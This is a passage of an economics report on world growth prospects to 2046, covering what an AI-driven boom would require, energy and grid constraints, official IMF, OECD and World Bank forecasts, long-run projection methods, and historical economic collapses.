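Growth of 5% would itself be extraordinary for advanced economies, which grew by 1.9% in 2025. If they stayed at 1.9%, the rest of the world would need to grow by 11.4%. If emerging and developing economies stayed at their 2025 rate of 4.4%, advanced economies would need to grow by 12.4%. The exact weights matter less than these growth rates. The Conference Board's regional figures imply that its group of mature economies accounts for up to 44% of world output. With that share, and 5% growth in advanced economies, the growth needed elsewhere rises from 9.3% to 9.6%.

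The requirement eases over time because the faster-growing economies become a larger share of world GDP. If advanced economies grew by 5% a year and the rest of the world by 9.3%, world growth would rise from 7.6% to 8.3% over twenty years. For world growth to average 7.6% over that period, the rest of the world would need to grow by only 8.8% a year.

Emerging and developing economies as a group have not come near that in recent decades. They grew by 6.0% a year from 2000 to 2007, when China was growing by 10% and commodity prices were rising. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and dozens of others would all have to grow almost as fast as China did then, and for almost three times as long. Liu and McKibbin report that output per person in upper-middle-income countries has risen nearly tenfold over the past six decades, which works out at 3.9% a year. In low-income countries it has hardly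 risen. They also cite a review of convergence research that found broad agreement that poor countries do not catch up simply because they are poor. Most of the progress came from removing inefficiencies, especially in government.

AI seems more likely to favour rich countries, at least at first. The World Bank notes that emerging and developing economies had less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity in mid-2025. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve work that AI could affect, compared with 40% in emerging and developing economies and 26% in low-income countries. So if AI caused 7.6% growth, the advanced economies might have to grow faster than 5%, and the others could grow more slowly than 9.3%.

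An AI boom confined to the United States would raise world growth much less. The US produces about 15% of world output at PPP. If it grew by 15% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, world growth would be

0.146 × 15% + 0.854 × 3% = 4.8%

With US growth of 2%, the rest of the world would have to grow by about 3.4%, not 3%, to match the 3.2% baseline. Using 3.4% raises the resulting world growth to 5.1%. At market exchange rates, where the US share is about a quarter, growth of 15% in the US and 3% elsewhere would give world growth of 6.0%.

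But the US share of world output would rise every year. If the United States grew 15% a year and the rest of the world 3.4%, the US share would reach a third after ten years and 59% after twenty. World growth would pass 7.6% after about eleven years and reach 10% by the end, averaging 7.3% over the twenty years. A boom in one country could therefore bring average world growth close to 7.6%, provided that it lasted two decades and the country ended up producing more than half of world output.

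That calculation assumes that US prices stay the same relative to prices elsewhere. A country's share of world GDP depends on the value of its output as well as the quantity. If AI made American output much cheaper relative to other goods, the US share and world growth would both rise more slowly than these figures suggest. But exports, cheaper technology and investment abroad would raise growth in the rest of the world.

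### Energy

Energy use rises with output unless each unit of output takes less energy. If energy use per unit of output falls by 2% a year, growth of 7.6% raises total energy use by 5.4% a year. Over twenty years the multiple is

1.076^20 × 0.98^20 = 4.33 × 0.67 = 2.9

so the world would use nearly three times as much energy as it does now. With growth of 3.2%, it would use only 25% more.

The assumption of 2% fits recent experience. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that electricity demand rose by nearly 3% in 2025, well over twice as fast as total energy demand. Total energy demand must therefore have risen by less than 1.5%. Output rose by 3.4%, so energy use per unit of output fell by at least 1.8%.

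China did better in 2025. Its energy demand rose by 1.7%, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, while its economy grew by about 5%. Energy per unit of output therefore fell by about 3%, partly because renewable electricity replaced coal, and coal plants lose most of the energy in their fuel as waste heat. If the whole world matched that 3% annual fall, growth of 7.6% would multiply energy use by 2.4 over twenty years. With a 1% annual fall, energy use would multiply by 3.5. Keeping energy use on the baseline path would require cutting energy per unit of output by 6% a year, about three times the present rate.

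The IEA projects that electricity use will nearly double by 2050 and that energy use overall will rise more slowly, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. Total energy use in 2050 would then still be less than twice today's level, whereas growth of 7.6% would have nearly tripled it four years earlier. The main scenarios in the agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* changed little from the previous year's, as Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports, even though the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had caused what the agency calls the largest energy shock in history. These projections describe demand in an economy growing at ordinary rates, so they show how far governments' and companies' present plans are from supplying nearly three times today's energy, but not that supplying it is impossible.

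Electricity use would have to grow even faster than energy use as a whole, because people are switching from fuels to electric cars, heat pumps and furnaces. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world electricity use at 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. In 2025 electricity use grew only slightly more slowly than output. At that ratio, output growth of 7.6% a year would raise electricity use by about 7.2% a year, about twice the forecast rate, and the world would need about 115,000 TWh after twenty years.

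Data centres would account for only a small part of this. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that their electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the November outlook raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000 TWh. That would be about 3% of world electricity demand. If data centres' use kept doubling every five years or so until 2045, it would reach about 8,800 TWh, less than a tenth of the 115,000 TWh. Most of the demand in an economy growing at 7.6% would come from the factories, buildings, vehicles and appliances that go with four times as much output.

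The extra output might consist mainly of things that take little energy, such as software, medical advice and research. Energy per unit of output would then fall much faster than 2% a year. But people who were four times as rich would probably also want larger homes, more travel and more air conditioning, and the 13 points of extra investment would use a lot of steel and cement.

Data centres matter more in the next few years, because they need large amounts of power in a few places and developers build them faster than utilities can connect them. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites the November outlook's count of 93 large AI sites under construction, which will together need about 50 gigawatts, equal to Great Britain's peak demand. If they ran at full power all year, they would use about 440 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. A data centre takes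 two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or a new substation takes roughly twice as long. Transformers are also scarce. In several major markets, announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak.

These delays affect much more than AI. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, including renewable power plants, batteries and large users such as data centres. Up to 1,600 GW of these projects could connect in the near term if grid operators installed equipment that gets more out of existing lines and regulators allowed more flexible connections. Annual spending on grids, now about $400 billion, would also have to rise by about 50%, according to Energize's *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall*.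 These upgrades and spending would serve electricity demand growing at about half the rate that an economy growing 7.6% a year would need.

Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) puts total energy investment at $3.4 trillion in 2026, a little under 3% of world GDP. Doubling it would take about a fifth of the extra $15.6 trillion in the investment calculation. But companies also have to expand transformer factories, train electricians and obtain permits before they can deliver the power. Such shortages would slow growth most in the early years, which would raise the rate needed later. If world growth stayed at 3.2% until 2031, it would have to average 9.1% for the following fifteen years to produce the same output in 2046 as a steady 7.6%.

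## Official projections and the case for slower growth

Official forecasters expect the world economy to keep growing by a little over 3% a year. In December 2026 the OECD raised its forecast for 2026 from 2.9% to 3.2% and projected 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, Xinhua reported. In October the IMF had forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Nordqvist, 2026, *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*).

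The World Bank's forecasts are lower, partly because it weights economies at market exchange rates. In June it forecast growth of 2.5% for 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*, describes as the weakest pace outside a recession in nearly twenty years. Xinhua's *World Bank lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 2.5 pct* (2026) reports that the bank expected 2.8% in 2027, 0.4 percentage points below the 2010s average.

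| Forecast | Weights | 2026 | 2027 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, December 2026 | PPP | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% in 2028 |
| IMF, October 2026 | PPP | 3.1% | 3.4% | – |
| IMF, April 2026 | PPP | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.1% a year in 2028–31 |
| IMF, April 2026 | Market | 2.6% | 2.6% | – |
| World Bank, June 2026 | Market | 2.5% | 2.8% | – |

The forecasts for 2027 depend on events that could easily turn out differently. The IMF assumed in October that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz would resume by March and that the boom in demand for AI would moderate. It also found that 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April, according to ABC News. The OECD warned that another shock would do more damage because households had been spending their savings and energy stocks had run down. But a single bad year has little effect on a twenty-year average. If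 growth in 2027 was one percentage point below forecast and the world never made up the loss, average growth to 2046 would fall by 0.05 points.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) projects that the world economy will grow by 3.1% a year from 2028 to 2031, compared with an average of 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. If that gap lasted twenty years, output would end up 11% lower than it would have been at the earlier rate. The IMF attributes the slowdown mainly to China, where it expects growth of 4.0% in 2027 as the workforce shrinks, the housing slump continues and returns on investment fall. It also expects slower growth in several other large Asian economies, the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Europe.

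### Potential growth

Potential growth is the rate an economy can sustain with its labour, capital and technology in normal use. The World Bank estimates that the world's potential growth fell from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to 2.8% in the 2010s, and it projects about 2.2% for the 2020s. In emerging and developing economies, potential growth falls from 5.9% in the 2000s to 4.1% in the 2020s.

Slower growth in total factor productivity explains more than 40% of the world slowdown, and weaker investment and slower labour force growth explain the rest. During the 2010s, potential growth also fell in 54% of emerging and developing economies, which produced 76% of the group's output.

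The 2.2% figure does not use PPP weights, which have raised recent forecasts of world growth by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Adding that difference gives about 2.6% to 2.8%, still 0.3 to 0.5 points below the IMF's projection for 2028–31.

Actual growth has been higher than the World Bank's estimate of potential growth. At market exchange rates, the world economy grew by 2.9% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Some of the excess may have come from the pandemic recovery and the AI investment boom, in which case growth should fall back towards potential. Alternatively, the estimate may be too low, because its figures for 2022 onwards are projections made before it was clear how well the economy would hold up. Economists can't observe potential growth directly, and they often revise their estimates when actual growth surprises them.

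### How economists build a long-run projection

The IMF's forecast covers only the first quarter of the period to 2046. For later years, economists usually project the inputs to production and calculate the output they would support. Liu and McKibbin surveyed 22 such studies of the global economy and found that 13 used the same basic method. It starts from the Cobb–Douglas function and adds human capital *H*, a measure of workers' skills:

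output per person = *A* × *k*^*α* × *H*^(1−*α*) × *L*/*P*

Here *A* is TFP, *k* is capital per worker, and *L*/*P* is the share of the population that works.

Population projections usually come from the UN. Researchers convert them into a number of workers by projecting how many people of each age will have jobs. Goldman Sachs, for example, assumes that people will work longer as they live longer. To project workers' skills, researchers extend past trends in years of schooling and estimate how much each year adds to a worker's output.

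Capital depends on investment, and many studies assume that unusual investment rates will return to normal. The accounting firm PwC, for example, assumes that very low rates in Africa will rise and very high rates in Asia's emerging economies will fall. Other studies estimate investment from savings, which tend to change as a population ages.

Projecting productivity requires the boldest assumptions. Researchers choose a growth rate for the technological frontier, usually the United States, and a speed at which other countries catch up. In the OECD's 2023 long-run model, labour efficiency everywhere eventually grows by 1% a year, and countries behind the United States close the gap by 2.4% a year.

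Suppose a country's labour efficiency is a quarter of the US level. If the 2.4% applies to the logarithm of the gap, catching up adds 2.4% × ln 4, or 3.3 points, to the 1% from technology, for total growth of 4.3%. After twenty years the country has reached 42% of the US level, and its growth has slowed to 3.1%. Growth has to slow in such a model because catch-up gets smaller as the gap closes. The OECD also carries forward some of each country's recent momentum, which this example leaves out. The shared catch-up method is part of the reason the studies broadly agree that world growth per person will decline.

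Projections depend heavily on the productivity growth rate assumed at the frontier. The OECD's rate of 1% a year would raise output per worker by 22% over twenty years. PwC assumes that US TFP grows by 1.5% a year. If the capital share is 0.4 and capital keeps pace with output, output per worker would then grow by about 2.5% a year, or 64% over twenty years. Researchers choose these rates based on past growth rather than deriving them from the model.

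The projections also differ on which countries will catch up. The Australian Treasury assumed that 66 countries had already reached their long-run position relative to the United States, so they never gain on it in the Treasury's projections. In the OECD's projections, every country converges on the US level. This helps explain why Liu and McKibbin found that studies broadly agree about advanced economies but differ considerably about developing ones.

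Liu and McKibbin's own projections to 2050 use a model called G-Cubed, which divides each economy into sectors and links countries through trade and capital flows. They expect ageing to limit the supply of workers and productivity growth in advanced economies to slow, though AI could offset that slowdown. They project a moderate effect from climate change by mid-century. How fast developing regions grow depends largely on their policies and institutions, which no one can project from a trend.

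### A simpler projection and its range

*Scenarios for Future Global Growth to 2050* (Kenny and Gehan, 2023), a working paper from the Center for Global Development, uses past data to estimate how a country's growth over a decade depends on its initial income, age structure, schooling and temperature. It then applies these estimates one decade at a time to reach 2030, 2040 and 2050. This method avoids assumptions about future TFP and investment.

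The central forecast is for world income per person to rise from about $16,000 to about $24,500 by 2050, in 2017 PPP dollars. The growth rates in the table are calculated from these incomes and the UN's population projection, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year.

| Version of the forecast | World income per person in 2050 | Growth per person per year | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
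| Low variant | $16,000 | 0% | 0.7% |
| With a time trend | $22,400 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Central | $24,500 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| With fixed differences between countries | $30,100 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| High variant | $39,000 | 3.0% | 3.8% |

All five rates of total growth are below 4%, and three are below 2.5%. But the model explains only 13% of the variation in growth, and Kenny and Gehan acknowledge that they tried several regressions before choosing one. Reasonable changes to the method also change the forecast substantially. For example, allowing for lasting differences between countries raises projected US income per person in 2050 from $75,600 to $93,400.

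If growth followed the OECD's forecast to 2028 and the IMF's rate to 2031, then fell steadily to the central forecast's 2.2% by 2046, it would average about 2.8% a year. Output in 2046 would be 1.72 times today's, compared with 1.88 times in the baseline.

In the low variant, the world economy would stagnate. To produce it, Kenny and Gehan lowered every country's growth by half the model's typical error, or about 1.8 points a year, in all three decades. They calculate that a single country has about a 3% chance of beating its forecast by at least that much in all three decades, and the chance of falling that far short is the same. If forecast errors were independent across countries, they would mostly cancel out, and the chance of the world as a whole falling that far short would be negligible. Global stagnation would therefore require causes that slow most large economies at once.

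### Ageing and education

An ageing population has fewer workers for each person it supports. In Kenny and Gehan's data, countries where the share of people over 65 is five percentage points higher grow about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly. The same increase in the share of children under 15 has almost the same effect. So a country can age without losing growth if its share of children falls as much as its share of older people rises. Many poor countries still have a lot of children and can expect a decline in that share to help them for decades. Rich countries and China have much less room for such a decline.

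Ageing may also make each worker less productive. Kenny and Gehan cite a US study by Maestas, Mullen and Powell, who attribute two thirds of the slowdown caused by ageing to slower productivity growth and one third to having fewer workers. Older populations may start fewer companies and produce fewer inventions. They also spend more on services such as care, where productivity rises slowly.

These relationships are correlations, and they come from a period when few countries had populations as old as Japan's is now. The number of older people is much easier to predict than its effect, because everyone who will be over 65 in 2046 is already alive.

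Education will probably add less to growth too. A country can replace a generation of workers who never went to school with one that has ten years of schooling, but only once. Kenny and Gehan project that average schooling will level off at a little over 13 years.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Ageing slows workforce growth, and TFP depends on new ideas, which have required more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by the number of researchers, adjusted for their cost.

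Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry had therefore fallen by almost 7% a year.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found a similar pattern across the US economy. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has declined somewhat. Research productivity is therefore 41 times lower, having fallen by about 5% a year. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

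The United States managed this for a long time because its population grew, more people went to university and a larger share of workers went into research. None of these trends can continue indefinitely. In semi-endogenous growth theory, which fits these findings, long-run TFP growth is proportional to the growth of research effort, so if research effort grew half as fast, TFP growth would eventually halve. This slowdown could take decades, and new researchers in China, India and elsewhere could delay it further.

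The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu challenged this reading of the evidence in 2025. They argued that the people best suited to research tend to choose it first, so as the profession expands, its new recruits are less suited to it. Average output per researcher would then fall even if ideas were no harder to find. The outlook for new ideas would therefore be better than it appears from the raw figures, but raising growth by hiring more researchers would not be much easier, because each new group of recruits would still add less than the last.

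Economy-wide TFP also changes for reasons unrelated to research, such as regulation, competition and measurement errors. The evidence from chips is more convincing because the output is a physical quantity and the researchers who produced it are easier to identify.

### Fragmentation

Governments have been raising barriers to trade, investment and migration. The IMF cites estimates that trade fragmentation alone could reduce world output by between 0.3% and 7% after ten years. A 7% loss would lower growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year for a decade, or 0.36 points a year on average over twenty years, while a 0.3% loss would be too small to notice.

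These estimates measure how much fragmentation would lower the level of GDP. Fragmentation could do more harm if it also reduced the growth rate by slowing the spread of technology to poorer countries. The IMF warned in October 2025 that technological decoupling and limits on sharing knowledge would restrain long-run growth.

In the earlier example, if fragmentation halved the speed of catch-up from 2.4% to 1.2% a year, the country at a quarter of the US level would grow by an average of 2.5% a year over twenty years instead of 3.6%. If emerging and developing economies as a group lost that much, world growth would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Halving is only an illustration, though, and many technologies cross borders even when goods do not.

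### Debt and climate damage

High public debt can slow growth by making investment more expensive. The IMF warns that doubts about the finances of a few major governments could raise borrowing costs in many other countries. Slow growth then makes the debt harder to manage. If a government owes 100% of GDP and growth falls from 3.2% to 1.4%, it must find another 1.8% of GDP every year, through higher taxes or lower spending, to stop the debt ratio rising faster. Cutting spending on roads, schools or research may lower growth further.

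Climate change will probably do most of its economic damage after 2046. Kenny and Gehan report that most studies of the effects of temperature put the loss of world output by 2100 at 1% to 3%, although some estimate 7% to 23%. Even a 23% loss would reduce growth by only about 0.35 percentage points a year if it built up evenly over the rest of the century. In Kenny and Gehan's own model, world income per person in 2050 is 1.8% lower on the most pessimistic emissions path than on the most optimistic one.

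Those calculations cover average temperature but not stronger storms or abrupt changes in the climate system. They also don't show the large differences between countries. Under the more pessimistic models, some African countries could be poorer in 2100 than they are today.

### What would bring average growth below 1.5%

Growth accounting can show how much these forces would have to add up to. On a balanced path,

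output growth = employment growth + (TFP growth + contribution of skills) / (1 − *α*)

If employment, skills and TFP follow present trends and the capital share is 0.4, this gives the 2.2% a year in the first row of the table. Each later row adds one change.

| Change, added to those above it | World growth per year |
|---|---|
| Capital grows only as fast as output | 2.2% |
| Employment growth falls from 0.7% to 0.4% | 1.9% |
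| The contribution of skills falls from 0.2 to 0.1 points | 1.7% |
| TFP growth falls from 0.7% to 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Fragmentation costs 7% of output over ten years | 1.0% |

Ageing and a levelling-off in education would bring the world into the range for stagnation only if TFP growth also fell. If TFP growth were 0.8%, the World Bank's projection for the 2020s, growth would stay at 1.9% despite the slower growth of employment and skills.

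For growth to average 1.4%, investment would also have to fall. With today's capital–output ratio and depreciation rate, a world growing by 1.4% needs to invest only 19% of its output, compared with about a quarter now. If it kept investing a quarter, capital would grow faster than output for many years, and growth over the two decades would average about 1.9%. Adding the worst estimate for trade fragmentation would lower that to about 1.5%, at the edge of stagnation.

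Under those conditions, several modest problems could reinforce one another. Companies that expect slow growth have less reason to invest, so investment may fall. Less investment lowers actual growth, and governments with high debts have little money to make up the difference.

Weak TFP growth could also cause stagnation, even without ageing. The Conference Board estimates that TFP grew by only 0.1% a year in 2011–19. If that rate returned and capital merely kept pace with output, world GDP would grow by 0.7 + 0.3 / 0.6, or 1.2% a year. The world avoided stagnation in the 2010s because capital contributed 2.5 points a year to growth, with China investing on an exceptional scale. China now gets lower returns on its investment, and no other country is ready to invest on that scale.

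The 0.1% estimate of TFP growth may be too pessimistic. The World Bank's estimate for the same decade is 1.1%, and using that figure in the same calculation gives growth of 2.9%. Estimates of TFP growth in the last decade therefore differ enough to change the projection from stagnation to something close to the baseline.

### How accurate forecasts have been

Kenny and Gehan also reviewed the record of earlier forecasts. The IMF's five-year forecasts have been only slightly better than assuming that recent growth will continue, with errors about 84% as large. The forecasts tended to be too high, and they failed to predict recessions. Ten-year forecasts that economics researchers made in 2006, shortly before the global financial crisis, were also much too high.

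Official forecasts are probably too optimistic partly because forecasters fail to predict recessions. A forecaster who expects a normal year every year will be roughly right in most years but far too high in a recession, so the forecasts will be too high on average. Any twenty-year baseline with no large downturn has the same problem, because two decades will almost certainly include at least one serious recession. The historical averages include recessions, so they are a useful check on official projections.

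Few organisations have published thirty-year forecasts that can now be checked. In 1992 the oil company Shell produced two scenarios for the period to 2020. In New Frontiers, open markets helped poor countries catch up quickly. In Barricades, countries turned inwards, and income per person roughly doubled both in the OECD's rich members and in the rest of the world.

The rich countries did worse than in Barricades, the pessimistic scenario. Their income per person rose by 45% between 1990 and 2020, or 1.2% a year, while doubling would have required 2.3% a year. The pandemic explains only a small part of the shortfall. In the rest of the world, income per person rose by 130% between 1995 and 2020, or 3.4% a year, much faster than in Barricades. Shell correctly expected poorer countries to gain on rich ones, but it overestimated growth in the rich countries. Most long-run projections take that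 growth rate as an assumption.

Population forecasts have done much better. In 1958 the UN projected 6.3 billion people for 2000, and the actual number was 6.1 billion. An error of 3% over 42 years is less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Most of the uncertainty about world output in 2046 therefore comes from output per person.

Liu and McKibbin argue that projections this long should not be judged by their accuracy. Unlike a short-term forecast, which is a prediction, a long-run projection shows what would happen under stated assumptions. They think it should help people make sensible decisions and compare policies, even if the world turns out differently. This is a fair description of what the studies do, but many readers treat the central projection as the most likely outcome, and sometimes as the average of all possible outcomes, when it may be neither.

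### What the projections assume about AI

The baselines in Liu and McKibbin's survey are deliberately cautious about technological breakthroughs and political upheavals. Liu and McKibbin write that such shocks will probably happen, but that their nature is too uncertain to build into a projection. A baseline can therefore leave out a large change that its authors think is quite likely.

The IMF's April forecast included investment in AI but no direct effect of AI on productivity. Data centres and chips raise GDP when companies build or buy them, whether or not they later make anyone more productive. The IMF estimated that faster adoption of AI could raise world growth by up to 0.3 percentage points in the near term and by 0.1 to 0.8 points in the medium term. The top of that range would raise annual growth from 3.1% to 3.9%, which would multiply output by 2.15 over twenty years.

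The World Bank also leaves AI's productivity gains out of its baseline and adds them in three separate scenarios for 2026 to 2039. The first two raise TFP growth by 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points. If potential growth otherwise stayed at 2.2%, they would lift it to 2.8% and 3.2%, both below its level in the 2000s. The third, transformative scenario adds 1.9 points and would lift potential growth to 4.1%.

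The World Bank calls these scenarios upper bounds because they assume that poor countries gain as much from AI as rich ones. But even the transformative scenario only matches past productivity growth, so the scenarios are upper bounds only if AI raises productivity no faster than earlier technologies did.

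## How world output has shrunk and what could shrink it again

World output rarely falls. Kose, Sugawara and Terrones (2020) found in *Global Recessions* that it fell only once between 1950 and 2019, in 2009. The pandemic caused another fall in 2020. Both falls were small. The contractions of the 1930s and 1940s were several times larger and are the best evidence on what a collapse would involve.

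### Past contractions

Economists often define a global recession as a fall in world output per person, even if total output grows. The World Bank's *How deep will the COVID-19 recession be?* (2020) counts 14 global recessions since 1870. Total output also fell in nine of them.

The table compares four contractions. The first two figures are World Bank estimates reported in The Jakarta Post's *Pandemic drives broadest economic collapse in 150 years* (2020). The 2009 figure uses market weights and the 2020 figure uses PPP weights.

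| Contraction | Fall in world GDP | Years of decline | Growth needed to regain the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–32 | 14.5% | 3 | 17.0% |
| 1945–46 | 13.8% | 2 | 16.0% |
| 2009 | 1.8% | 1 | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 2.7% | 1 | 2.8% |

World output recovered within a year of each of the two recent falls. After 1932, growth of 4% a year would have made up the loss by about 1936, seven years after the peak, so the Depression probably meets the definition of a collapse.

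The fall of 1945–46 is harder to interpret. The World Bank attributes the sharp drop in 1946 to the return to a peacetime economy, although bombing and defeat had ruined Germany and Japan. Weapons count towards GDP, and governments had stopped buying them in huge quantities. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) reports that US GDP per person fell by 16% to 1947 while consumer spending hardly changed. At 5% growth, the world would have needed about three years to make up its loss.

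World output per person fell by more than 6% in 1914, when the First World War began. Another recession lasted from 1917 to 1921, when the end of the war and the influenza pandemic overlapped.

World output fell by more than 10% twice in 156 years, which implies a 1.3% chance of such a fall each year and a 23% chance of another within twenty years. Excluding the 1945–46 fall, on the grounds that it was mostly a change in what governments bought, lowers the twenty-year chance to 12%. Neither estimate is reliable, because both falls came within the same 17 years and the Depression helped to bring about the war. The eighty years since then without such a fall are only weak evidence that the risk has declined, because at 1.3% a year a gap that long would occur by luck about a third of the time.

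### How often disaster strikes a country

National records contain many more cases of falling output. Barro and Ursúa assembled annual GDP data for 36 countries, in most cases going back to the nineteenth century. They defined a disaster as a fall of at least 10% in output per person from peak to trough, over one or more years. They found 152 disasters since 1870, with an average fall of 21% over three and a half years.

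To find how often disasters begin, Barro and Ursúa divided their number by the number of normal years. The data cover 4,653 country-years, in 530 of which a disaster was under way:

152 / (4,653 − 530) = 3.7% a year

At that rate, a country has a 53% chance of at least one disaster in twenty years. But the rate is an average, and it changed a lot over time. The rich countries in the sample had only six disasters after the Second World War, while the others had 24.

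A world collapse is much less likely than a national one because other countries keep growing during most disasters. Russia's output per person fell by 48% between 1989 and 1998, according to Barro and Ursúa's *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (2011), but the world economy grew. On a smaller scale, the war in the Middle East has disrupted oil and gas exports in 2026. The IMF expects output in Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by at least 10% this year but the world economy to grow by 3.1%, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The count of disasters also gives Iceland and Uruguay the same weight as the United States, although their economies are far smaller.

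Suppose that disaster countries lose 21% of their output over three and a half years while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. For world output to fall by 10%, the disaster countries would need to produce about two thirds of it.

Disasters sometimes hit many countries at once. Barro and Jin (2020), in *Rare events and long-run risks*, estimated how often this happens, using consumer spending in 42 economies from 1851 to 2012. In their model, the world switches between a normal state and a disaster state, and the chance of entering the disaster state is 2.9% a year. A country not already in a disaster has a 0.66% chance of entering one each year when the world is in the normal state, and a 36% chance when the world is in the disaster state. Over three years at the higher rate, about three quarters of such countries would enter a disaster.

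At a rate of 2.9% a year, the chance of a world disaster within twenty years is 44%. This is not the chance of a 10% fall in world GDP, because the model identifies periods when spending fell in many countries at once, without weighting the countries by size. The estimate also depends on about four episodes: the two world wars, the Depression and possibly the influenza pandemic. The financial crisis of 2008–09 is not among them.

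Many disasters are also temporary. When Barro and Ursúa smoothed the data to remove short-lived falls, the number of GDP disasters dropped from 152 to 70. Barro and Jin cite earlier work that found that countries eventually recovered, on average, about half the loss in consumption.

The largest falls in output follow a fairly regular pattern. If *b* is the share of output lost, *z* = 1/(1 − *b*) is the ratio of normal output to disaster output. Among severe disasters, the number above a given *z* is roughly proportional to *z*^−3.5. A 70% loss has twice the *z* of a 40% loss, so losses of at least 70% should be 2^−3.5, or 9%, as common as losses of at least 40%. The 2008 data contain 14 losses of at least 40%, which implies one or two of at least 70%. There was one, in Germany, where output per person fell by 74% in the years up to 1946.

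In wars and epidemics, most of the expected harm comes from the very largest events. Drawing on research of this kind, the economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks* that economic downturns do not have such long tails. An ordinary financial crisis is therefore unlikely to destroy most of the world's output, and a loss that large would probably need a cause outside the economy.

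### Official adverse scenarios

International organisations publish scenarios for outcomes worse than they expect. In mid-2026 the OECD forecast world growth of 2.8% in 2026 and 2.7% in 2027 if the Middle East conflict ended soon. If the conflict lasted into 2027, growth would be 2.1% in 2026 and 1.8% in 2027, with recessions in some countries, according to Newsquawk's *OECD projects global growth will slow to 2.8% in 2026* (2026).

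The IMF considered two bad scenarios in April. In the adverse one, with oil at $100 a barrel, growth in 2026 fell to 2.5%. In the severe one, energy disruption continued into 2027, people came to expect higher inflation and credit tightened. Newsquawk's *IMF World Economy Outlook* reports that oil rose to $110 in this scenario and growth was about 2% in both years, which the IMF described as close to a global recession. The IMF's October outlook includes a scenario with trouble in both commodity and bond markets, which also leads to slower growth rather than collapse.

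In the OECD's bad case, world output at the end of 2027 is about 1.6% lower than in its main forecast. If the world never made up the loss, average annual growth to 2046 would be 0.08 percentage points lower. The Depression cut world output by a percentage nine times as large.

The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry a quarter of the world's seaborne oil, has so far done less harm than the scale of the disruption suggested. Xinhua reports that the IMF estimates the closure would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adapted, but that the actual loss was about 0.3 points. Gulf exporters found other routes, producers elsewhere pumped more and buyers drew on their stocks.

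These scenarios are meant to help governments and central banks plan for the next year or two. They vary oil prices and interest rates but leave out a war between great powers or a pandemic much worse than the last one, so they are not evidence that a collapse is impossible.

### Great-power and nuclear war

War caused most of the worst economic disasters on record. Of the 14 national falls in output of 40% or more, 13 happened during the two world wars. Japan lost half its output per person, France 41% and Greece 66%. GDP grew in other combatant countries. Britain's rose during both wars, but consumption fell by 17% because the extra output went to the military.

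A long conventional war could therefore leave world GDP higher for a while even as it made people poorer. Any loss of output would depend on where the fighting took place. If war halved output in countries that produce half the world's GDP, world output would fall by a quarter even if output elsewhere held steady. A blockade or a break in supply chains would also affect many neutral countries, because economies now depend more on foreign trade. Kose and colleagues report that world exports and imports together rose from less than 20% of GDP in the 1950s to more than 55% in the 2010s.

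The best estimates of the chance of nuclear war over a similar period come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 110 specialists and 41 forecasters with strong track records how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist answered 5% and the median forecaster 1%. These are informed opinions rather than calculated frequencies, because no such war has ever happened.

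A nuclear war could do far more damage to world output if burning cities put enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight. Xia, Robock, Scherrer and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) modelled how different amounts of smoke would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could starve after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Losing 60% of workers would by itself cut output by 42%, assuming a labour share of 0.6 and no damage to capital.

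Researchers disagree about the amount of smoke. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a regional nuclear war and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. The famine estimates also assume that countries stop trading food. But even without cooling, a large nuclear war would destroy ports, power grids and financial centres that the rest of the world relies on, so a collapse in output seems very likely.

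### A severe pandemic

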